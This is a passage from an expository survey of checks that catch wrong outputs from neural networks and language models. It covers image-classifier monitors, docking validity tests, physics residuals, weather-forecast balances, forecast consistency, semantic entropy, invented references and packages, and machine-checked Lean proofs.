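| Objects in 100 categories | 66.8% | 84.2% | 6.6% | 86% |

The false alarm rate is lowest for the digits, but false alarms make up the largest share of alarms there because the network so rarely misreads a digit. The same problem was more serious in a driving test. SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 steering errors by one network but, judging by the published scores, also raised about 400 false alarms.

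On the study's ten-category images, 63% of one network's wrong predictions had a confidence above 80%. SelfChecker caught 49% of that type of network's errors on the same images. Xiao and colleagues don't say how many of the errors it caught were confident, but we can estimate a range if both figures describe the same network. Even if SelfChecker caught all the less confident errors, which make up 37% of the total, the remaining 12% must have been confident. It therefore caught between 19% and 78% of the confident errors.

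Three years later, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce SelfChecker's results in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. The published code included only one image network, a small one for the ten-category images. On this network, SelfChecker caught 64.0% of wrong predictions with a false alarm rate of 3.0%, close to the original 61.9% and 2.0%. So the method works as reported on that network, but the reproduction doesn't confirm the average of 60.56% over all the image tests.

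Pinconschi and colleagues then applied SelfChecker to networks that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. It crashed until they changed how it estimates typical layer responses. After the change, it caught nearly all the wrong predictions of most of the bank networks, but it also flagged more than 70% of the correct ones, and for one network it flagged every prediction. The exact rates are doubtful, because the study lists 202 wrong predictions for the first bank network in one place and scores SelfChecker against 538 in another. Still, a monitor that flags most correct answers is of little use, and SelfChecker's good results on images did not predict how it would perform on other data.

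The study also tested Prophecy, a tool that learns rules about which internal responses accompany wrong answers. On the ten-category images it caught only 5% of errors, because the network had made few mistakes on its training images for Prophecy to learn from. When Pinconschi and colleagues balanced the examples of right and wrong answers, Prophecy caught 74%, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 18%.

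### Asking other networks

More recent work compares several networks rather than the layers of one. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a monitor that needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. For images, SPROUT combines five measures. Two come from the classifier's confidence scores, two from whether other networks agree with the classifier's answer, and one from how well a further network can reconstruct the image, which indicates whether the image is unusual. A small model then decides whether to reject the answer.

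Khokhar and colleagues trained this deciding model on three sets of images and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until each set had been the test set. On photographs of food, one classifier was wrong on 16.7% of images. SPROUT caught about 80% of these errors, leaving undetected errors on 3.3% of all images. It caught almost all errors on the ten-category images that Xiao and colleagues had also used, but only a small share on photographs of flowers and of facial expressions. A designer therefore can't assume that SPROUT will work on a new kind of image without testing it.

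Agreement with other networks accounted for about 59% of the total weight in the decisions, compared with 33% for the classifier's own confidence. SPROUT therefore depends less on confidence than a simple cut-off does, but the other networks supply additional predictions rather than a structural expectation. An error they share will pass, as it did when the lidar and the camera both missed the deer.

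The result for food may also be partly due to the choice of classifier. It was AlexNet, the oldest of the six networks in the study, and the others may have been better at recognizing food. If so, using one of them instead might have prevented many of the same errors with less delay, since SPROUT makes image classification about five times slower. By comparison, Antonante and colleagues' most accurate method needed less than a millisecond to interpret a set of test results, because Apollo's three sensors had already provided separate results to compare.

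## Checks on scientific predictions

Scientific predictions should be among the easiest AI outputs to check, because chemistry and physics set tight limits on what is plausible. A given type of chemical bond always has nearly the same length, and heat flow obeys a known equation at every point. A car's monitor has to work with much looser expectations, such as the top speed of a cyclist.

### Fitting a drug to a protein

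Many drugs work by sitting in a pocket of a protein. Docking software predicts the drug molecule's pose, meaning its position and shape in the pocket. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average (root-mean-square). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and many chemical bonds are about 1.5 ångströms long. By 2023, several AI developers claimed that their methods beat conventional docking software by this measure, but they had not tested whether the predicted molecules were physically possible.

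Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, assembled such tests in a free software package. The main ones are:

| Property | A pose passes if |
|---|---|
| Identity | The molecule has the same formula, bonds and three-dimensional arrangement (such as left- or right-handedness) as the one supplied |
| Bond lengths and angles | They are no more than 25% outside their normal range |
| Flatness | Flat rings and double bonds stay within 0.25 ångströms of a plane |
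| Internal clashes | Atoms that are not bonded to each other keep a minimum distance |
| Energy | The pose has at most 100 times the average energy of 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
| Fit with the protein | No atoms are too close to the protein's, and less than 7.5% of the molecule's volume overlaps with it |

The user already knows which molecule to dock, so none of these tests requires the true pose. Buttenschoen and colleagues set the thresholds so that nearly all poses measured in crystals would pass. An earlier study had used an energy limit of 7, which 95% of crystal poses met. They raised the limit to 100, which rejected only one crystal pose in each of their two test sets (85 and 308 complexes).

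On the smaller set, which included many complexes that the AI methods had trained on, the tests changed the ranking:

| Method | Correct position | Correct position and passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (AI) | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind (AI) | 59% | 5.9% |
| Uni-Mol (AI) | 45% | 12% |
| Gold (conventional) | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina (conventional) | 58% | 56% |

TankBind put 50 of the 85 molecules in the right place, but only 5 of those passed every test. The other 45 had real errors. TankBind often got the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms wrong, which turns the molecule into a different substance.

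The tests were less informative about position. On the larger set, which contained only complexes that none of the AI methods had trained on, DiffDock produced more valid poses than the other AI methods, but few were in the right place. Only 12% of all its poses were both correctly placed and valid, compared with 58% for Vina and 55% for Gold. Buttenschoen and colleagues also adjusted each pose with a conventional model of the forces between atoms. The adjustment repaired many of the invalid AI poses, but DiffDock still did worse than Vina and Gold.

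### Newer models and altered binding sites

Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein and the drug together, a method called co-folding. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 places the drug correctly in 80.5% of cases on an updated version of the larger set, and in 93.2% if the user specifies the pocket. The comparison with conventional software from 2023 is therefore out of date, although researchers still worry that some test complexes resemble the training data.

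Some developers now build the plausibility tests into the model. The Boltz models can apply simple physical forces while they generate a pose, a feature called steering. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that steering roughly doubles the running time and increases accuracy. *PoseX* (2025) shows two example complexes in which Boltz-1x, the version with steering, avoided the handedness errors that AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and plain Boltz-1 made. But Boltz-1 and Boltz-1x were about equally likely to recover at least half of the true contacts between drug and protein. Both did so in 54% of cases on one test set, and their rates were within about one percentage point of each other on two more. Steering seems to remove the errors that validity tests catch but leave most of the others.

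Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, looked for such errors by changing the binding site. In CDK2, a protein that binds the molecule ATP, they replaced the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place. One version used only glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction. Another filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine, and a third replaced each amino acid with a dissimilar one. In a separate test, they kept the protein unchanged but replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel.

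AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 mostly kept the molecule in or near its original place. Masters and colleagues then ran physical simulations to estimate how likely it was to stay there. For unaltered CDK2 and ATP, the probability was 61%.

| Change | Simulated probability of staying bound | Clashing atoms in the AI poses |
|---|---|---|
| Binding site replaced with glycine | 42% | None obvious |
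| Binding site packed with phenylalanine | 0% | In several |
| Binding site replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0% | In several |
| ATP's phosphates replaced with positive groups | 0% | None |

The glycine poses may not be errors, since ATP still stayed bound for much of the simulation. Validity tests would catch some of the errors in the packed and dissimilar sites, because the atoms overlap. They would probably miss the errors with the positive groups, because PoseBusters tests distances, shapes and the molecule's own energy, but not whether the molecule's charges suit the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 had moved the molecule partly out of the pocket by the last of these changes, while the other two models had hardly moved it.

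Confidence scores did not reveal the problem either. Masters and colleagues repeated the three binding-site changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the true pose before the change, and 42% to 52% still matched the original pose afterwards. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports similar failures in both structure and confidence when AlphaFold and ESMFold, another structure-prediction model, receive mutated protein sequences.

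Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because the models look up related proteins in a database. A protein with 11 changed amino acids probably still brings up the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same.

Those inputs were deliberately unnatural, but a real drug can lead to a similar error. Zovegalisib binds to a hidden pocket in the protein PI3Kα. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, every model tested put it in the protein's ATP site instead, about 16 ångströms away, even though the models predicted the protein's overall shape well. A drug in the wrong pocket can still have perfect bond lengths and no atomic clashes.

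Altering the binding site could serve as a plausibility check. The monitor would raise an alarm if the model still placed the molecule in the same position after its pocket was destroyed. This alarm would indicate a problem with the model's reasoning, but it wouldn't show that the original pose was wrong. AlphaFold 3 would have failed this check on CDK2, yet its pose for the unaltered protein was only 0.2 ångströms from the true pose.

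### Putting a prediction back into its equation

Many physical quantities obey a differential equation, which relates their rate of change in time to how they vary in space. For the temperature u along a metal rod, it is the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is how fast a point warms up. On the right, α measures how well the metal spreads heat, and the second derivative measures how much warmer a point's surroundings are than the point. Engineers usually solve such equations numerically. Neural networks trained on those solutions can be far faster, but their predictions may not satisfy the equation. The residual is the left side minus the right side, calculated from the network's prediction.

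Suppose the thermal diffusivity α is 1 square centimetre per second, roughly the value for copper, and a network predicts temperatures of 34, 30 and 30 degrees at three points 1 centimetre apart. The second derivative at the middle point is about 34 − 2 × 30 + 30 = 4, so that point should be warming at about 4 degrees per second. If the network predicts 30.1 degrees there a tenth of a second later, the predicted warming is only 1 degree per second. The residual is 1 − 4 = −3 degrees per second, and it can be calculated without knowing the true temperature.

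Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this check to networks that predict waves, fluids and the plasma in fusion reactors. One of the plasma networks is about a million times faster than the conventional solver, so checking every prediction with the solver would cancel the gain in speed. They ran each network on many starting conditions, calculated the residuals and set a conformal threshold that a chosen share of predictions, such as 90%, would stay within. A prediction with a larger residual could then go to the conventional solver.

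The conformal method described earlier was calibrated on outputs known to be correct. Gopakumar and colleagues instead calibrate on whatever the network produces, which requires no true solutions but means that a 90% threshold rejects about one prediction in ten whether the network is good or bad. In one fluid test, about 95.5% of the residuals fell within the 95% limits for both familiar and unfamiliar starting conditions, although the network's error was about 35 times larger on the unfamiliar ones. A designer therefore also has to look at the size of the threshold, which Gopakumar and colleagues suggest comparing with the residual of a single conventional simulation.

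*Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses the same residual to choose which cases to simulate for further training.

### A rod at the wrong temperature

Suppose a rod is at 20 degrees along its whole length, and a network predicts 40 degrees everywhere and at all times. The predicted temperature does not change over time, so the left side of the heat equation is zero, and it does not vary along the rod, so the right side is zero too. The residual is therefore zero, even though every predicted temperature is 20 degrees too high.

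The heat equation describes how temperature differences even out, and it holds equally well for a hot rod and a cold one, so a monitor needs another fact to tell them apart. If ice water or a thermostat holds the ends at a known temperature, comparing the reported end temperatures with it reveals the error. If the ends are insulated, the only condition there is that no heat flows out, which means the temperature has no slope at the ends. The 40-degree rod also meets that condition, so only the starting temperature can reveal the error.

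Gopakumar and colleagues leave boundary conditions out of their main experiments. They add one in a preliminary test, but it requires a slope of zero at the edge, which the 40-degree rod would meet. They do not check the initial state because the network receives it as input, but a network could receive 20 degrees and output 40 at the next step. A monitor can catch this if it includes the supplied temperature in the first rate of change. With steps of a tenth of a second, the first residual would be 200 degrees per second, and all later ones would be zero.

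A slow drift is harder to catch. If the reported temperature rises by 0.01 degrees per second, the residual is never more than 0.01, but the error reaches 20 degrees after about half an hour. No heat can enter or leave an insulated rod, so the monitor could compare the rod's average temperature with its starting value. *ANCHOR* (2025), a method for monitoring a neural solver during a simulation, similarly estimates the error in the average separately. Uneven errors fade as heat spreads along the rod, but errors in the average accumulate.

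*Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators* (2026) converts the residual into an estimate of the prediction's error. The method solves a simplified, linear version of the equation to find the correction that would bring the residual to zero. This works if the prediction is already close to the truth and the equation, with its boundary and initial values, has only one solution. Without those values, the estimated correction for the 40-degree rod would be zero.

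### How well the residual tracks the error

Real predictions are rarely as extreme as the uniform rod, so the residual may still be a useful guide. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) tested this in *NeuroForge* on 200 predictions of the airflow around aircraft wings. A randomly chosen prediction from the worst tenth had a larger residual than a randomly chosen one from the rest 87% of the time. Disagreement among five networks did slightly better, at 89%, and combining the two measures reached about 90%. But running five networks took about ten seconds per flow, while computing the residual took about a thousandth of a second.

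The residual was much worse at locating errors within a flow than at ranking whole flows by error. Regions with large residuals tended to have larger errors, but the rank correlation between residual and error was only about 0.2 for individual points, compared with 0.6 for whole flows.

A smaller residual did not always mean a better prediction. Jabbary and Ghanavati calculated the flow on a grid too coarse for the thin layer of slow air next to the wing, and they left out part of the turbulence equation, so even the reference solutions had an average residual of 0.19. A uniform stream of air, as if the wing were not there, had a residual of zero. Checking that the air stands still at the wing's surface should show that the uniform stream is wrong, just as checking the end temperatures does for the hot rod. But on this coarse grid, the uniform stream still scored lower with that check, at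 0.07 compared with 0.19 for the reference solutions.

This makes the residual a poor target for correction. When Jabbary and Ghanavati applied three rounds of a correction learned from true solutions, the squared error in one component of the air's velocity fell from 3.9 to 2.3, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. One network's predictions were so smooth that 160 of the 200 had smaller residuals than the reference solutions. A monitor could therefore treat an unusually small residual as suspicious too.

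### Weather forecasts that break physical balances

AI predictions have had the most practical success in weather forecasting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* that AI models now match or exceed the best conventional forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Most of these models learn from past weather without being required to obey physical laws, and researchers soon found forecasts that broke them.

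One check tests for geostrophic balance. Away from the equator and the ground, the Earth's rotation makes large-scale wind blow along lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how fast the pressure changes across them. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that winds and pressure patterns from Pangu-Weather, an early AI model, became less consistent with each other the further ahead it forecast. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) reported in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* that AI forecasts often violate conservation laws.

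Current evidence on the balances themselves is more favourable. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compared three AI models with ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. Two of them, GraphCast and Aurora, were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5 at most heights, and ArchesWeather was much closer. This was mostly because AI forecasts are smoother. Smoothing ERA5 to the same degree removed most of the difference. The real atmosphere is never perfectly balanced, so *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) measures how much a forecast's imbalance exceeds that of the reference data.

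Suppose a forecast gets tomorrow's temperature right to within a degree, but its winds don't match its pressure pattern. The expectation that they match is sound, and the violation is real. But an alarm about the winds would be a false alarm for someone deciding whether to protect crops from frost, because the temperature they need is correct. A monitor's false alarm rate can therefore depend on who uses the output.

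Some users need the parts of a forecast that are wrong. The 2023 study of Pangu-Weather found that the small departures from geostrophic balance had implausible strength in an example forecast. These departures determine where air rises and rain forms, so anyone who calculated rainfall from the winds would get a poor result. Violations may also affect the forecast itself. When Sha and colleagues made a model conserve air, water and energy, its forecasts improved, most of all at longer range. In *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, Subramaniam (2025) trained a model to respect that balance more closely and found improvements mainly beyond 7 to 10 days. Neither result shows that a residual can identify which individual forecasts are bad.

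Very long forecasts provide a more direct test. Wang and colleagues used FourCastNet 3, a model designed for forecasts of about two weeks, to forecast up to two years ahead. They monitored hydrostatic balance, which links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, because warm air expands. At −70 °C, the layer between pressures of 100 and 50 hectopascals should be about 4,120 metres thick, and each extra degree adds about 20 metres. The model predicts temperatures and heights separately, so the monitor can calculate the thickness from either.

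All 20 runs eventually produced infinite or undefined values. The average residual crossed a threshold of about 16 metres at least 58 days before this happened in every run, when the global average surface temperature typically still looked normal. The threshold was above every value calculated from ERA5 for 2000 to 2015, so ordinary weather would rarely set off the alarm. When Wang and colleagues began correcting the forecasts at the first alarm, all 20 runs lasted the full two years.

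The same threshold was less reliable for other models:

| Model | Crossed the threshold | Two-year forecast without correction |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | Yes | Broke down |
| Aurora | Yes | Remained stable |
| SFNO | No | Remained stable |
| Pangu-Weather | No | Cooled and lost most of its Arctic seasons |

Aurora is a false alarm if the check is meant to predict whether a model will break down. Its residual stayed above the threshold, but its surface temperatures over two years averaged only 0.4 degrees below ERA5. Four other models, GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and FuXi, crossed the threshold and went badly wrong in the long run.

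Pangu-Weather's error was nearly the same as the one in the hot rod example. The whole column of air cooled, and its layers thinned by the right amount, so heights and temperatures still agreed. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare the temperature with what is normal for the season. Wang and colleagues use seasonal ranges based on 2000 to 2015 in their correction for FourCastNet 3. But normal temperatures, unlike hydrostatic balance, may change by 2050, so a monitor that relies on such ranges could flag a correct forecast of a record heatwave.

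## Checks on language models' answers, code and proofs

Much of what language models produce has some structure that a monitor can check, even though no conservation law applies to prose. The probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to one, a cited paper has to exist, and each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones. These checks differ in how many wrong answers they exclude. Testing forecasts for logical consistency excludes few of the false ones, while a proof checker excludes almost every false step.

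### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a law will pass by 2030 and, when asked separately, a probability of 0.5 that it won't. Nobody can check either forecast against the outcome yet, but the two probabilities should add up to 1 because exactly one of the two things will happen. They add up to 1.2, so at least one is wrong.

This is a parity relation with a residual of 0.2, and it has the same weakness as the pipe balances. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 leave no residual, even if the law never passes. They may also be less accurate than the inconsistent forecasts. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the law never passes, the inconsistent forecasts score 0.49 and 0.25, while the consistent ones score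 0.81 each.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The tester picks questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers that break the relation. Among other systems, they tested Leela, a chess engine that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. A beginner can therefore use this check to prove such an engine wrong, though only rarely. A search that bred difficult positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

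The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Expectation | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
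| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule links four forecasts. The chance of A times the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens, because both products are the chance that A and B both happen. The scoring partly explains why GPT-4's 58.8% looks far worse than its other results. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

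### Whether inconsistent forecasters are inaccurate

A year later, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether inconsistency correlates with inaccuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They used questions settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so they could measure accuracy as well as consistency. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and used 500 sets of related questions per check for most forecasters.

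Paleka and colleagues' main score treats the probabilities as prices and measures the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failure. The pair 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.04. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they score almost 0.06 because mistaking an 11% chance for 1% is a much bigger error than mistaking 50% for 60%.

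The table gives results for four of the checks. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini's failures, market / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P, times Q if P happens, equals P and Q | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| And: P and Q together fit the chances of each | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
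| Negation: P and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Or: P or Q fits the chances of each | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% |

The conditional check tracked accuracy well, and better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. On the news questions, forecasters that failed the negation check more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. This may be because a forecaster can pass the negation check without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. Those answers fail the conditional check, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

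These correlations compare a small number of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They don't show that a model's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones, which is what a monitor would need. With this threshold, a monitor would also flag more than half of o1-mini's negation pairs. At least one probability in each flagged pair would be wrong, but the error might be only five percentage points.

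Making forecasts consistent on one check did not reliably make them consistent on others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the consistent ones that a trader would bet on. For example, forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite become about 0.6 and 0.4. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks, so the new forecasts, like the adjusted pipe flows, may balance and still be wrong.

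### Comparing a model with itself

Most answers contain no probabilities, but a monitor can ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their method generates ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

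SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0. If seven name one variant and three the other, it is 0.61.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording, because that method counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

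Semantic entropy isn't strictly a plausibility check, since it compares a model's answers only with each other. The three wrong birthdays from the earlier example would all pass a check for valid dates, but their semantic entropy would be high because they disagree. However, Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it has learned a common misconception.

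In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness. They generated 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, depending on the model and the questions, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they recurred. Guessing would give 50%. An error that a model repeats every time has almost no entropy, so it looks at least as reliable as a correct answer.

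Repeated errors may also become a larger share of the total as models grow. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Long answers present a similar difficulty, because a model that has written one false claim can continue from it without much uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined runs of consecutive false claims within an answer. The later claims in a run had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the claim that began it, and they outnumbered those first claims by nearly four to one.

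Researchers have improved on semantic entropy by adding other signals. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one only 60% of the time, while a detector that combined it with 30 other measures reached 82%. Other methods use more than one model, since different models often make different errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a model's internal activity, which scored between 69% and 86% on repeated errors. Adding a second model's internal activity raised this to between 79% and 93%. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) instead pooled the answers of several similarly strong models before calculating the entropy. This raised detection scores by an average of 5.6% over the typical model in the group, but only 1.8% over the best one.

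### References that do not exist

A reference gives a monitor something outside the model to consult. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. They searched for every title in four indexes of published papers, then tested whether the identifier, such as a DOI, led to the same paper. Finally, they compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record. Each step excluded more of the 24,518 responses:

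| Test passed | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| The title belongs to a real paper | 43% |
| The identifier also leads to that paper | 31% |
| The journal, year and authors are also correct | 15% |

Models declined to answer in under 2% of cases, and the remaining 55% of responses named papers that Topaz and colleagues could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the share of invented papers was 35%, and 32% of responses were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.8 invented papers least often, for 10% of requests, but it declined more than half the requests, and 21% of the references it did supply were invented. The models had no access to web search, so assistants that look up papers may do better.

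The second test is a simple form of analytical redundancy, because the title and the identifier should both determine the same paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Either would pass an existence check alone, but the mismatch reveals an error. Checking the author list catches more errors, because models often gave the correct first author of a real paper and invented the others.

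Existence checks also raise few false alarms. *GhostCite* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged just over half of 331,809 references from language models as invalid. In a manual check of 400 flagged references, 392 were invalid. The other eight were real sources that the automatic check could not confirm, such as works that were not papers. In a second sample of 400 references that had passed, all were valid.

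These results imply a false alarm rate of about 2%. That matters little when half the references are invented, but if only one in 100 were invented, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A monitor can set doubtful cases aside for a person to check, as the one in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) does. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of that monitor's "existing" verdicts and 88% of its "fabricated" ones, but only 43% of its "unresolved" ones.

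Tests with artificial errors can make such monitors look better than they are. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a checker that was 97% accurate on generated fakes but 90% on real cases.

None of these checks shows that a source supports the claim it is cited for. If a model writes that a drug prevents strokes and cites a real trial that found no effect, the title, identifier, journal, year and authors can all be correct. Topaz and colleagues did not test for support, which they consider a matter for expert review. Several papers may support the same passage, so a monitor can't rely only on comparing the model's citation with the passage's original reference.

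### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers usually install some of their code as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected almost 200,000 coding answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned in the answers did not exist. A 2024 study with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore improved little, but the one open model in the newer study, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others.

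Looking up a name in a registry takes one request, but the result depends on what the monitor looks up and when. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used lists of packages from 2025 and flagged some correct code. Python programs can refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, such as "skimage" for scikit-image. Correcting for these differences and querying the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

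Attackers can also make the check pass by registering a name that models tend to invent and putting malicious code under it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, one of them with malware. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

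*Names Can Hurt* (2026) illustrates how much a check can miss if it only tests whether a package exists. Its detector also considered a package's description and history, and it flagged 179 suggestions from coding models. Half of those names existed on PyPI, many of them lookalikes of well-known packages. Some belonged to legitimate projects, so not all were necessarily dangerous. But a program that installs a lookalike runs someone else's code, and an existence check does not flag it.

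### Code that passes its tests

A program can use only real packages and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes a function that takes a year and returns the number of days in it. A type checker confirms that each value is of the declared kind, such as a whole number or text. It would catch the function returning the text "365 days" where the program needed a number, but it would miss a result of 400, because 400 is also a whole number.

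Tests are stronger because they compare the function's output with known answers for a few inputs. Suppose the model's function treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year and leaves out the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 pass, but the function is wrong for 1900 and 2100. Only three years in every 400 expose the error, so a test on a random year has a 0.75% chance of catching it, and 100 random tests have a 53% chance. A test for 2100 would always catch it, but the person who writes the tests has to think of that case. If the same model writes the function and the tests, it may leave out the exception in both.

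Some tests can check an output without knowing the correct answer. If a function sorts a list of numbers, the output should be in ascending order. An empty list would pass that check, so the test should also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Only one list meets both structural requirements, so together they catch every wrong output on the inputs tested. Covering the untested inputs takes a proof that the function meets both requirements for every possible list.

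### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians increasingly write machine-checkable proofs in Lean, a programming language in which both the theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. A wrong step anywhere in the proof causes an alarm that identifies the step, so the error is also easy to isolate. The proof provides the redundancy that this check needs, because a bare claim that a theorem is true would leave the kernel nothing to test.

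On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had confirmed four things:

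- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers written by other people.

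Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists further checks, including one that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. The additional checkers matter because a kernel is software and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, mentions that developers had found a bug in Lean's kernel earlier in the year. Two of the other checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

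Proof checking can also find errors that experts have missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious.

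The largest problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they reached the theorem by a different route. So when a proof checker raises an alarm, the argument has failed, but its conclusion may still be true.

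### Whether the theorem says what its author meant

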